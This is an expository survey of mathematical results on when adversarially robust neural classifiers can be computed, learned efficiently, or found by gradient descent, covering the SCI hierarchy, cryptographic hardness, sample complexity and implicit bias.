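Deciding whether an infinite sequence of bits contains infinitely many 1s, for example, needs two limits. Let Γ_{n₂,n₁} output "yes" if at least n₂ of the first n₁ bits are 1s, and "no" otherwise. As n₁ grows, the output converges to "yes" if at least n₂ bits in the whole sequence are 1s, and to "no" otherwise. As n₂ then grows, this limit converges to "yes" if the sequence contains infinitely many 1s, and to "no" otherwise.

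One limit is not enough. Suppose that algorithms Γ₁, Γ₂, … always converged to the right answer. We can build a sequence on which they fail, starting with zeros. If the zeros continued forever, the right answer would be "no", so some Γₙ answers "no" after reading finitely many bits. We switch to ones after the bits Γₙ has read, continue until some later algorithm answers "yes", and then switch back to zeros. Repeating this produces a sequence on which the answers keep switching between "yes" and "no", so they don't converge.

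### Which answers can be verified

A single limit can come with different guarantees. The strongest is that the n-th output is always within 2⁻ⁿ of the correct answer, which is what "computable" has meant in the earlier sections. The SCI literature calls the class of problems that can be solved with this guarantee Δ₁, and the class of problems solvable with one limit, with or without an error bound, Δ₂.

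Two classes lie between them, and in each an algorithm can make only one kind of error. For a yes-or-no question in Σ₁, some algorithm never answers "yes" wrongly, although it may answer "no" for a long time before it changes to "yes". Whether a sequence contains a 1 is such a question, because finding a 1 proves that the answer is "yes". In Π₁, the reliable answer is "no". When the answer is a set of points, every point in a Σ₁ algorithm's output lies close to the true set, but some of the set may be missing, while a Π₁ algorithm's output covers the whole set but may include false points.

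These classes matter for computer-assisted proofs, which need certainty in one direction only. No algorithm can decide for all real numbers a and b whether a < b, but if the inequality is true, computing enough digits of a and b will confirm it. Hales's proof of Kepler's conjecture relied on confirming inequalities in this way.

The same distinction applies to software that warns of its own failures. Boche and colleagues give the example of the sign function, which is −1 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones. A computable smooth function can approximate it well except near zero, and a program can confirm this for inputs outside a known interval around zero. But a warning that is always present when needed and absent otherwise requires deciding, for every input, whether the approximation is within ε of the truth. No algorithm can do this on a connected set of inputs, unless the approximation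 is that accurate everywhere or nowhere.

### How the index relates to older classifications in logic

The names Σ and Π come from logic, where they classify statements by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate. "There is a place with a 1" uses one quantifier. The question that needed two limits uses two: "For every m, there is a 1 after place m."

Sorg compares the index with a more recent classification based on Weihrauch reducibility. Problem A reduces to problem B if a machine can translate an input for A into an input for B, get a single solution from an oracle for B, and translate that solution back into one for A. Sorg defines a problem's rank as the number of times one must iterate the operation "take the limit of a convergent sequence" for the problem to reduce to the iterated operation.

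Sorg shows that some yes-or-no problems have an index of 0 but an infinite rank, the largest possible gap between the two measures. This happens because the general definition of the SCI restricts how much an algorithm reads but not what it does with the readings. If the input is one real number and an algorithm may read it exactly, a single reading determines the answer to every question about that number, including questions that no machine can answer.

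This generality strengthens impossibility results, as it did for the "general algorithms" of Bastounis and colleagues, but it also means a low index doesn't guarantee a usable method. To address this, Sorg requires one machine to produce every approximation in the tower from its indices and the input.

### Learning how a system evolves

Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko use the index to classify a different learning task in *Adversarial Dynamical Systems Reveal Limits and Rules for Trustworthy Data-Driven Learning*, which *Nature Communications* published in 2026 under a revised title. They consider a system whose state x changes to F(x) at each time step, where F is unknown. Each data point is a pair consisting of a state and its successor, and an algorithm can obtain as many pairs as it needs, to any precision.

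The goal is to learn the spectrum of the system's Koopman operator. This operator takes a measurement g, such as the temperature at one place, and returns its value one step later, g(F(x)). It is linear even if F is not. If a measurement φ satisfies φ(F(x)) = λφ(x), its value is multiplied by λ at every step. A λ of size 1 describes a steady oscillation or a constant, and a smaller λ describes decay. The spectrum here consists of all λ for which measurements can satisfy this equation to any desired accuracy.

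Colbrook and colleagues prove that one limit is not enough to compute the spectrum for two familiar classes of systems: continuous, invertible maps of a disc that preserve area, and smooth, invertible maps of an interval with bounded derivatives. In each class, no sequence of algorithms converges to the correct spectrum for every system. Even with unlimited data, every sequence of randomised algorithms has at most a 50 percent chance of converging for at least one system in the class.

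The proof resembles the argument about bits. At each stage, an algorithm has sampled F at only finitely many points. The adversarial system matches F at those points but differs elsewhere in a way that drastically changes the spectrum. Repeating this on smaller and smaller discs makes the algorithm's output alternate forever.

The 50 percent limit comes from choosing an adversarial system for each algorithm, so it isn't an error rate for predictions in general. Colbrook and colleagues call such failures "neither rare nor pathological". The classes of systems are standard, but proving that every algorithm fails on some system doesn't establish how often a given algorithm fails on systems in nature.

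They trace the difficulty to two causes. Averages over time can converge arbitrarily slowly, so an algorithm may be unable to tell when it has enough data. It may also be unable to distinguish temporary behaviour from permanent behaviour. Each cause costs one limit, and a suitable assumption removes it:

| What is known about the continuous system | Limits that are enough |
|---|---|
| It preserves volume, and F has a known modulus of continuity | 1, with error bounds |
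| F has a known modulus of continuity | 2 |
| It preserves volume | 2 |
| Nothing more | 3 |

A modulus of continuity bounds how far apart F(x) and F(y) can be, given the distance between x and y. Colbrook and colleagues prove that no method using only two limits can solve the problem in the last row. Even for smooth, volume-preserving maps of a torus, which are very regular systems, no single-limit algorithm can determine whether the operator has any exact eigenvalue other than 1. This is relevant to neural networks used to find coordinates in which a system becomes linear, because such coordinates depend on exact eigenvalues.

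### Error bounds and Arctic sea ice

The standard method, extended dynamic mode decomposition (EDMD), approximates the operator by a finite matrix and computes the matrix's eigenvalues, many of which can be spurious. The new algorithm searches for values of λ that minimize the error in the equation φ(F(x)) = λφ(x). It uses the modulus of continuity to determine how many measurements the available data can support. For volume-preserving systems, this error bounds the distance from λ to the true spectrum. The guarantee covers only the values found, so parts of the spectrum may still be missing.

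Colbrook and colleagues tested the approach on monthly satellite records of Arctic sea ice from 1979 to 2021. They kept only patterns with small errors and used them to predict, up to six months ahead, where ice would cover at least 15 percent of the sea. They compared their forecasts for 2012 to 2020 with those of IceNet, a deep-learning model from 2021, and SEAS5, a physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The new method was more accurate than both at every lead time beyond one month, though the margins were small, with average accuracies roughly between 93 and 96 percent. But it needed far less computation than IceNet, which has 44 million trainable weights and took more than a day to train on a graphics processor. The new method used at most 260,100 parameters and took less than a second on a laptop.

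This is good evidence that discarding doubtful patterns improves forecasts, but it doesn't test the theorem that gives error bounds. The Arctic is losing ice, and several of the identified patterns decay over time, which cannot happen in an invertible system that preserves volume. The computed errors still indicate how consistently a pattern has evolved in the data, but they don't bound the error of a forecast.

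Colbrook and colleagues also suggest that their results may help explain hallucinations in large language models, and the University of Cambridge repeated the suggestion when it announced the paper. The analogy is that a language model also generates its output one step at a time, and a small change in a prompt can lead to a very different text, as a small change in the starting point does in a chaotic system. However, the theorems concern recovering a spectrum from observations of an unknown system, and the paper reports no experiment on a language model. Sensitivity to the prompt also does not make a model's answers false, because two very different answers can both be true.

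## Robust networks that could be computed, but only with too much time or data

For some tasks, an algorithm would certainly find a robust network given enough time and data, but it may need too much of either to be useful. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n³. If the time grows like 2ⁿ, even inputs of moderate size take too long to process.

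Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible explanations for fragile classifiers: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. They argued for the third, partly because a lack of data is often not the obstacle. Suppose a list of K classifiers contains a robust one. With unlimited time, an algorithm can test every classifier on every small change of every training example. The chance that a bad classifier passes shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, so the number needed grows only like log K. For networks with a million 32-bit weights, log K is in the tens of millions, but the algorithm would have to test K classifiers, and K has almost ten million digits.

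### A task that is hard without a key

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) presents a task in which no efficient algorithm can avoid searching the whole list, under a standard cryptographic assumption. The task uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string of bits (the seed) into a long string that no efficient algorithm can tell from truly random bits. Class 0 consists of truly random strings and class 1 of the generator's outputs.

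A robust classifier exists because the generator's outputs are rare. If it turns 500-bit seeds into 1,000-bit strings, at most about one in two billion random strings can be turned into an output by flipping 100 bits or fewer. A classifier that answers "1" whenever the input is within 50 bits of an output therefore tolerates 50 flipped bits. But computing this classifier efficiently would break the generator.

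To make an efficient classifier exist as well, Bubeck and colleagues chose a generator with a secret key, the Blum–Blum–Shub generator. The key is a pair of large primes p and q, and N is their product. From a starting number, the generator repeatedly takes square roots modulo N and outputs 1 for each odd root and 0 for each even one. There are four roots to choose from each time, and it takes the one that is itself a square modulo N. With N = 77 and a start of 4, the roots are 9, 25, 16 and 4, so the bits are 1, 1, 0, 0. (The first step is right because 9² = 81 = 77 + 4.)

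Each string in class 1 contains the seed followed by these bits. Anyone who knows p and q can recompute the bits and compare. Without the key, the strings look random under the quadratic residuosity assumption, which is that no efficient algorithm can recognise squares modulo N without knowing the factors of N. The number of examples needed is only proportional to the length of the key, because there is one classifier for each possible key.

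This task is hard even without an adversary. To make ordinary classification easy, Bubeck and colleagues add to every string one bit that reveals its class. An adversary who always sets this bit to 0 leaves the learner with the original hard task. The extra bit is the same kind of shortcut as x₂/δ in the row of points.

### Repairing damaged strings

Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, noticed that the key in this construction lets its owner check an intact string but not repair a damaged one. The owner can try every possible repair, but there are about 166 million for a 1,000-bit string with three flipped bits, and about 10⁸⁵ for one with 50. The known efficient classifier therefore tolerates only a fixed, small number of flipped bits.

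Their remedy is an error-correcting code, which stores a message with enough redundancy that a decoder can recover it after some bits have changed. They combine it with a pseudorandom function F_k, which assigns a bit to each string x in a way that no efficient algorithm can predict without the key k. The examples are

class 0: (0, Encode(x, F_k(x)))

class 1: (1, Encode(x, 1 − F_k(x)))

for random strings x. Someone with the key ignores the first bit, decodes the rest, computes F_k(x) and compares it with the decoded bit. This works even if an adversary has flipped an eighth of all the bits. Without the key, and with the first bit erased, a learner has to predict F_k on strings it has never seen, so no efficient learner does noticeably better than a coin toss.

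Each example rules out about half of the wrong keys, so roughly n examples are enough to determine an n-bit key. A learner with unlimited time could try all 2ⁿ keys and then write the classifier as a network, using the circuit translation described at the start. So a stable and accurate network of moderate size exists, and an algorithm can find it, but no efficient algorithm can.

Degwekar and colleagues vary the construction in two ways. In one variant, class 0 consists of the codewords of a random linear code, and class 1 consists of the same codewords with every bit flipped. A learner can even generate new examples of both classes, but it can't classify noisy ones. The other variant replaces F_k with a function that no efficient algorithm can compute better than by guessing, even with a key. The robust classifier then exists as a mathematical function, but no network of practical size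 can compute it.

### Could photographs be like this?

Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse. Any task for which an efficient robust classifier exists but is hard to learn yields a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. Modern cryptography is built on such functions. The researchers would be very surprised if sorting natural images produced cryptography, and they suggest that for natural tasks the right algorithm may not have been found yet.

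This is a weak reason for optimism. Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, so the converse doesn't rule out hard natural tasks. It also covers only a strong kind of hardness, in which one efficient adversary defeats every efficiently learned classifier. A better reason for optimism is that people easily recognise slightly altered photographs. A brain can therefore implement a robust classifier for photographs, but this doesn't settle how hard it is to learn one from labelled pictures.

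### Why training works although it is NP-hard

Training a neural network can be computationally hard even when it doesn't have to withstand adversarial attacks. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Froese and Hertrich (2024) prove in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* that it is NP-hard to decide whether any choice of weights lets a ReLU network with one hidden layer of k neurons fit n given data points. This holds even with two input dimensions, one output and a target error of zero.

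The proof turns a logic puzzle into training data. The puzzle is to make some variables true and the others false so that each of several groups of three contains exactly one true variable. The main building block is a "levee", a function that equals 1 along a straight strip of the plane, slopes down on both sides and is 0 elsewhere. Four neurons are enough for one:

ρ(t+2) − ρ(t+1) − ρ(t−1) + ρ(t−2), with t = x₂ − s·x₁.

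Froese and Hertrich arrange data points so that four neurons can fit them only with a levee whose slope comes from a short list. Each slope represents a choice in the puzzle, and further points make the choices consistent, so fitting all the points perfectly amounts to solving the puzzle. They cite an exact algorithm that takes on the order of 2ᵏ·n^(dk) steps for n data points, d inputs and k neurons, or about 10⁴³ steps for 100 points, two inputs and ten neurons.

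Training a network is harder still when it has a second output. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) shows that the problem is then equivalent to deciding whether a polynomial in many variables, with integer coefficients, has a real root. Most experts think this is harder than any problem in NP. Some training sets of whole numbers can be fitted perfectly only with irrational weights.

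Engineers still train networks every day, and several features of these proofs explain why. The theorems apply only when there are fewer neurons than data points. With at least as many neurons as points, a perfect fit always exists for consistent data and is easy to find. The hard data sets are built to encode puzzles, and only an exact fit counts as a solution. Froese and Hertrich's theorem also rules out getting within a fixed factor of the lowest error, because when that error is zero, any multiple of it is also zero. It leaves open whether an algorithm can always get within a small additive error.

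The hardness of the cryptographic tasks is more difficult to get around. It holds for randomly chosen keys and random examples, and it applies to every efficient learner, whatever kind of classifier the learner outputs. Using a larger network or accepting an approximate fit doesn't help.

### Results that depend on assumptions

Most of these theorems about time rest on an assumption about what efficient algorithms cannot do.

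| Hard task | Assumption | Algorithms covered |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising generator outputs | Quadratic residuosity | All efficient ones |
| Predicting F_k behind a code | One-way functions exist | All efficient ones |
| Classifying noisy codewords | Learning parity with noise is hard | All efficient ones |
| Fitting a small network | P ≠ NP | All efficient ones, in the worst case |
| Finding a hidden subspace | None | Statistical-query algorithms |

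The last row is the main result of the 2018 paper by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn. A statistical-query algorithm can request averages over the data, such as the average of some formula over class 1, and receives them with a small error, but it has no access to individual examples. Many training methods work in essentially this way, although stochastic gradient descent does not strictly qualify (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022, *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*).

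In this task, the data look like Gaussian noise in almost every direction. The two classes cluster in different places only within a hidden subspace, and even there their averages, variances and many higher moments match those of the noise. Exponentially many nearly perpendicular subspaces could be the hidden one, and each query gives useful information about only a tiny fraction of them. Bubeck and colleagues prove that finding a robust classifier takes exponentially many queries, even if the answers are extremely precise. A learner with access to individual examples and unlimited time would need only a number of examples proportional to the dimension. As before, an extra coordinate that reveals the class makes ordinary classification easy.

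Nobody has proved the assumptions in the table, so any of them could be false. They also differ in strength. A fast method for factoring would break the quadratic residuosity assumption, and a large enough quantum computer would be able to factor quickly. The construction with F_k would work as long as any one-way function exists.

### One example or fifty-five

The theorems about data need no assumption about computing time. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study examples of the form

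x = yθ + σz,

where y is the label, 1 or −1, θ is an unknown vector of d numbers, and z is standard Gaussian noise. The length of θ is √d, so a typical entry has size 1. The noise level σ is a small constant c times d^(1/4), which for large d exceeds the signal in each coordinate.

A single example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner multiplies the example x by its label y to get w = yx, a noisy copy of θ, and classifies a new input x′ by the sign of w·x′. The signal contributes d or −d to this dot product, depending on the class of x′. The products of noise with noise have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a total of size about σ²√d = c²d. If c is small, this is much smaller than the signal, so the classification is usually correct.

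An adversary who may change every coordinate by up to ε can prevent this cancellation by choosing each change to push the sum in the wrong direction. Together, these changes can shift the sum by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). Since each entry of w is mostly noise, this shift is roughly εσd, which exceeds the signal, d, once ε is larger than about 1/σ. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in w by a factor of √n, and so reduces the shift to about εσd/√n, as long as w is still mostly noise. The signal is then larger than the shift if n exceeds about ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d. For the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image, √d is about 55, so robust accuracy needs on the order of 55 examples, up to constants and the factor ε², while ordinary accuracy needs one.

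Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learner can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, every entry of the best estimate of θ is smaller than ε. The adversary subtracts this estimate from new examples of one class and adds it to those of the other. The two classes then look the same to anyone who has seen only the training data, so every classifier is wrong about half the time.

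The number 55 is meaningful only as a ratio. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, far more than 55, but ordinary classification of photographs also takes far more than one example. In the 2018 experiments, a network trained against attacks withstood them on almost all of its CIFAR-10 training images but on only 47 percent of new ones. This gap is consistent with a shortage of data but doesn't prove there was one.

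The ratio also depends on the data. If every coordinate is either 1 or −1, rounding undoes any change smaller than 1, and one example is again enough for robust accuracy. Building this rounding into a network greatly reduced the data needed on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

### When the answer lies outside the class

Guarantees in learning theory are usually required to hold for every data distribution. The number of examples needed then depends on the VC dimension v, the largest number of inputs that the classifiers in a class can label in every possible way. If some classifier in the class is perfect, about v/ε examples are enough to reach an ordinary error rate of ε.

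Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, show that a VC dimension of 1 does not guarantee robust learning if the learner must choose a classifier from the class. Their example uses 3m widely separated points, all with correct label 1. Each classifier in the class outputs 1 everywhere except at m flaws, one near each of m of the points, where it outputs −1. No two classifiers share a flaw, so the VC dimension stays at 1.

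Suppose that the data come from only 2m of the points and that one classifier has all its flaws near the other m. After m examples, the learner has seen at most m points. It must choose a classifier with m flaws but cannot determine which unseen points never occur. On average, at least half of the flaws are near points that do occur, which gives a robust error of at least 1/4. Combining these constructions for every m gives a class for which no amount of data is enough.

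A majority vote among any three of the classifiers solves the problem. No two classifiers share a flaw, so at most one of the three is wrong at a given place, and the vote is right everywhere. The vote isn't a member of the class, but it can still be used in practice. If the class consists of all networks with a given architecture, a vote among several of them is in effect a larger network.

Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that such "improper" learners always succeed when the VC dimension is finite, but their bound on the number of examples could grow exponentially with v. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, achieved linear growth for a slightly relaxed version of the problem. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, achieved it for the original problem with a simple method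 that trains classifiers robustly on random subsamples and combines their votes. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, then proved optimal bounds that also cover data on which no classifier is perfect. Up to constant factors, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, whatever perturbations the adversary uses.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof uses the fact that, if a perfect robust fit exists, a classifier trained on a subsample makes no mistake near any example in that subsample. Any classifier that makes a mistake near an example must therefore have been trained without that example, and a class of small VC dimension can't produce many different patterns of such mistakes.

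This result is compatible with the Gaussian example because the two make different comparisons. Linear classifiers with 3,072 inputs have a VC dimension of about 3,072, so a guarantee that holds for every distribution takes thousands of examples, with or without an adversary. The Gaussian data are unusually easy for ordinary learning, and robust learning benefits less from this.

The vote can still take a lot of computation. Montasser proves that the number of training runs may have to reach 2^(v+1) − 1, however many examples are available, though for linear classifiers roughly v runs are enough. Each run must also find a classifier with the lowest possible robust error on its subsample. In the task with F_k this step is infeasible, because a single run on enough examples would find a classifier about as good as one with the key. So the 2026 theorems remove the need for extra data, but training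 can still take too much time.

### Accurate at every input

Robust error is an average over examples, so a few inputs may still go badly wrong. Some applications, such as solving differential equations, need a small error everywhere. Berner and colleagues assume that the unknown function is itself a ReLU network, with d inputs between 0 and 1, L layers of width up to 3d and weights of size at most c. An algorithm may choose the sample points one by one, at random if it likes, and it receives exact values. To guarantee an error of at most 1/1024 at every input, it needs at least

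m ≥ 2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2))

samples. For d = 15, c = 2 and L = 7, this is about 10¹⁶⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The proof uses networks that are zero everywhere except for a narrow spike. If one divides the input space into more than m cells, at least one contains none of the m samples, and an algorithm can't tell a spike there from the zero function. The average error is much easier to control, because a narrow spike takes up almost none of the space.

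Approximation theory counts the neurons needed to represent a function, so it does not capture this difficulty. Here the target is a small network, so a network can represent it exactly, but the samples do not determine it. Grohs and Voigtlaender had earlier called this the "theory-to-practice gap". Berner and colleagues also found it in trained networks. In one experiment with 100 samples, the largest error was about eleven times the average error.

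The theorem is less relevant to stability, because a function with such steep spikes isn't stable itself. It also assumes that nothing is known about the target except the size of the network. If a polynomial approximates the target well, for example, far fewer samples can be enough.

### Robust learning and the halting problem

The bounds on sample size allow the learner to be any function of the data, even one no machine can compute. Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024), in *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, require the learner and its classifiers to be computable. They find classes that can be learned computably and can be learned robustly, but cannot be learned both computably and robustly. The inputs are whole numbers, so the result does not depend on inexact data.

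In one example, the adversary may change the even number 2i into the odd number 2j + 1 if the i-th computer program, run on the input i, halts within j steps. Checking whether a particular change is allowed is easy, but finding out whether 2i can be changed at all is the halting problem. Every classifier in the class gives all odd numbers the same label. Suppose the data contain 2i with label 1 and 2k with label 0. If program i halts, the odd numbers need label 1, and if program k halts, they need label 0. A learner restricted to the class would have to work out which program halts when exactly one does, and still stop with an answer when neither does, which Gourdeau and colleagues prove no algorithm can do.

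For these two data points, a classifier outside the class again avoids the problem. Given 2j + 1, it runs program i for j steps and answers 1 if the program has halted. But Gourdeau and colleagues give another example, in which no classifier is perfect and computable learners fail even if they may choose a classifier outside the class.

These examples need inputs with infinitely many possible perturbations, or at least no computable limit on their number. With eight-bit images whose values may each change by at most eight levels, an algorithm could try every perturbation, so this kind of non-computability can't occur. But an image of 3,072 values has up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ perturbations to try.

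## Why gradient descent can pass over a robust network

On some data, a robust network exists and a simple rule quickly finds an equally robust classifier, yet gradient descent produces a fragile network. This limitation is narrower than the hardness results, which apply to all efficient algorithms, because a different training method might avoid it, but almost everyone uses gradient descent.

### Which solution training selects

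A large network can usually fit its training data in many ways, and the cost function may not distinguish between them, as classifiers A and B showed. The solution that training reaches depends on its path through the parameters. Researchers call a training method's systematic tendency towards certain solutions its *implicit bias*, and have studied it mostly to explain why large networks do well on new data.

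The best-understood case is a ReLU network N that assigns an input x to class 1 or −1 by the sign of N(x). A common cost for an example with label y is log(1 + exp(−y·N(x))), which gets ever closer to zero but never reaches it. Once every example is on the correct side, larger weights always lower the cost, so the weights grow forever and only their direction settles. Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved that under gradient flow this direction approaches a stationary point of the problem

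minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example,

where θ is the list of all parameters. A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but need not be one. Their theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks of any width.

The network's margin is the smallest value of yᵢ·N(xᵢ), and training tends towards a large margin relative to the size of the weights. For a linear classifier, this maximises the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest example, which is the most robust choice. In a network with a hidden layer, a large margin relative to the weights can conflict with robustness.

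### A fragile network with smaller weights

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, illustrate the conflict with d examples in d dimensions. The i-th example has √d in position i and zeros elsewhere. The first half have label 1 and the rest −1. For d = 10,000, every example has length 100, and any two are about 141 apart. Their two networks are R and S below, and T is a third that combines neurons:

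R(x) = Σⱼ yⱼ·ρ(0.02·xⱼ − 1)

S(x) = Σⱼ yⱼ·ρ(0.01·xⱼ)

T(x) = ρ(0.01·(x₁ + … + x₅₀₀₀)) − ρ(0.01·(x₅₀₀₁ + … + x₁₀₀₀₀))

All three output exactly 1 or −1, as required, on every example.

| | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2 |
| Sum of squared parameters | 20,004 | 200 | 2.8 |
| Length of change that reaches the decision boundary | 50 | 1.41 | 1 |

(Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weight leaves the output unchanged. The table gives the smallest sum that such rescaling allows.)

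R is robust because its biases keep a neuron off until its own position rises to 50, so small changes in thousands of positions have no effect. In S, each of these neurons is exactly at its threshold. Adding 0.02 to each of the 5,000 positions of the opposite class switches on 5,000 neurons, whose small contributions together cancel the correct output. But R's biases are also the main reason its sum of squares is 100 times that of S, so a preference for small weights favors S over R.

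### From the example to a theorem

Vardi and colleagues prove that this happens for a family of datasets. They take m training examples of length √d, with at least a fixed share in each class. If no dot product between two different examples exceeds c·d in absolute value, for some constant c below 1, there is a network with m hidden neurons that keeps its answer on every example under any change to the input of length up to (1 − c)√d/4.

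The negative result needs examples that are closer to perpendicular. Let q be the largest dot product in size between two examples, and suppose that

m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(q + 1)).

Then, for every stationary point of the margin problem, a single vector z with length of order √(d/m) defeats the network on all the training examples. The attacker subtracts z from the examples in class 1 and adds it to the others. If q stays bounded and m is proportional to d, the length of z doesn't grow with d at all, while the robust network tolerates changes proportional to √d. (The example with 10,000 points has three times as many as the theorem allows, but the mechanism is the same.)

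The proof uses the fact that at a stationary point every neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of training examples. The vector z is a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ, so it has a component along each example. Subtracting z lowers the input of every neuron that pushes the output toward class 1 and raises the input of every neuron that pushes it away, and together these changes reverse the output. Since z depends only on the data, the same attack works on every two-layer network that gradient flow might reach, whatever its width or starting weights.

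For random points, the limit on m is only about √d/log d, or roughly ten points when d = 10,000. In experiments with d up to 1,000, Vardi and colleagues used as many as d^1.5 points, and a single small perturbation still changed the class of every point at or near the margin. These made up at least 92 percent of the points. Networks with 100 neurons and with 8,000 were about equally fragile. However, the points had random labels, and training continued until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, far lower than is normal in practice.

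### Good predictions on new examples, and still fragile

The theorem concerns the training examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends it to new examples. The data form k clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and each cluster belongs to one of the two classes. With at least k·(ln d)² training examples, or about 66 per cluster for d = 3,400, every stationary point of the margin problem classifies nearly all new examples correctly. But if both classes contain a fixed share of the clusters, one perturbation of length about √(d/k) reverses nearly all of those classifications. A network that tolerates changes of length √d/8 exists, so the ratio between the two lengths grows like √k.

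Extra neurons don't help here, although under the law of robustness a network can be too small to fit noisy data smoothly. A robust classifier isn't hard to compute either. If the clusters are tight, the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the label of the closest training example, is accurate and tolerates input changes of a size proportional to √d. The fragility on these data therefore comes from the training method, not from a shortage of data, neurons or computing time.

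The theorem's assumptions are demanding. For ten exactly perpendicular clusters with noise of standard deviation 1 in every coordinate, each input must have about 50 million coordinates. If the noise is small enough that its total length is about 1, roughly 3,400 coordinates are enough, close to the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. But real photographs don't fall into a few tight, perpendicular clusters.

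Both theorems describe the limit of training as time goes to infinity. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) follows ordinary gradient descent for a finite number of steps, starting from small random weights. It proves that every neuron's weight vector comes close to the sum of all the cluster centres in one class, so the network resembles T in the table. Averaging separates the classes, but it makes every neuron sensitive to changes in the direction of every cluster. This proof is even more restrictive in one respect, because it requires d to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰.

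### Changing the activation or the labels

In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024), Min and Vidal replied that the same bias can lead to robust networks if the activation function is changed. For an input of length 1, their "polynomial ReLU" multiplies a neuron's usual output by cosᵖ⁻¹(θ), where θ is the angle between the input and the neuron's weight vector. With p = 1, this is the ordinary ReLU. A larger p weakens the neuron's response to inputs that point in a different direction from its weight vector.

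A case with two perpendicular cluster centres in the same class shows the effect. Suppose a neuron starts with tiny weights, at 30° from the first centre and 60° from the second. Early in training, the weights stay tiny and mainly turn. Each centre pulls the neuron with a strength proportional to cosᵖ⁻¹ of its angle:

- **p = 1:** The pulls are equal, so the neuron turns towards the average of the centres, at 45° from each.
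- **p = 2:** The pulls are in the ratio 0.87 to 0.5. Their sum points exactly along the neuron, which doesn't turn.
- **p = 3:** The ratio is 0.75 to 0.25. The sum lies 18° from the first centre, so the neuron turns towards that centre and keeps going.

With p above 2, different neurons can therefore align with different clusters. If the K cluster centres have length 1, input changes of length about 1/√K can fool a network of averaged neurons, whereas a network with separate neurons withstands changes of almost √2/2 ≈ 0.71 for any number of clusters. No classifier can exceed √2/2, because centres of opposite classes are only √2 apart.

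In 2024, the claim that training reaches these networks was partly a conjecture. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proved it for p > 2, without any adversarial examples in training. The proof assumes that each neuron starts clearly closer to one cluster centre than to the others. Random weights in high dimensions don't satisfy this assumption, though experiments with random weights still reached the robust classifier. The proof also assumes extremely small starting weights, with a scale of around 10⁻⁸⁰, up to logarithmic factors, for ten clusters and noise of length 0.1.

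In one experiment, with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, ordinary two-layer ReLU networks failed to become robust, as did a four-layer network and a network with the S-shaped tanh activation. Depth alone therefore does not ensure robustness on such data, although there is no comparable theorem for deep networks.

The evidence from real images is more limited. In the 2024 paper, small networks learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, and a larger p made them more robust with no loss of accuracy. But the neurons did not learn individual digits, so something other than the proposed mechanism may explain the gain.

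Another remedy is to give the network more detailed labels. Li and colleagues prove that if each training example is labeled with its cluster instead of its class, gradient descent learns separate neurons and reaches the best possible robustness, up to a constant factor. The labels alone don't guarantee this, since a fragile network can also fit them with almost zero loss, but here the implicit bias of gradient descent favors the robust network. They also trained ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with either two or ten labels. The networks trained with ten labels were more robust when both were tested on the same two-class task.

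### A starting size that no algorithm can choose

The size of the starting weights also matters in diagonal linear networks, which Wind, Antun and Hansen connected to basis pursuit. These networks output ψ₁a₁ + ψ₂a₂ + …, where ψᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². If the only training example is a = (1, 2) with target 1, and every uᵢ and vᵢ starts at α, gradient flow ends near ψ = (0.2, 0.4) when α is large and near ψ = (0.0007, 0.5) when α is 0.001. Both solutions fit the example exactly.

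This happens because each uᵢ grows at a rate proportional to its own size and to aᵢ, like money at compound interest. From a tiny starting value, u₂ has to grow for a long time before it is large enough to fit the target, and by then u₁ is far behind. A small starting value therefore leads training towards a sparse solution.

In this case the implicit bias can favour stability. If an adversary may change every aᵢ by up to ε, the output changes by at most ε(|ψ₁| + |ψ₂| + …), and basis pursuit minimises the sum in brackets. The bound is 0.6ε for the first solution and about 0.5ε for the second. If the limit is instead on the Euclidean length of the adversary's change, the first solution is more stable.

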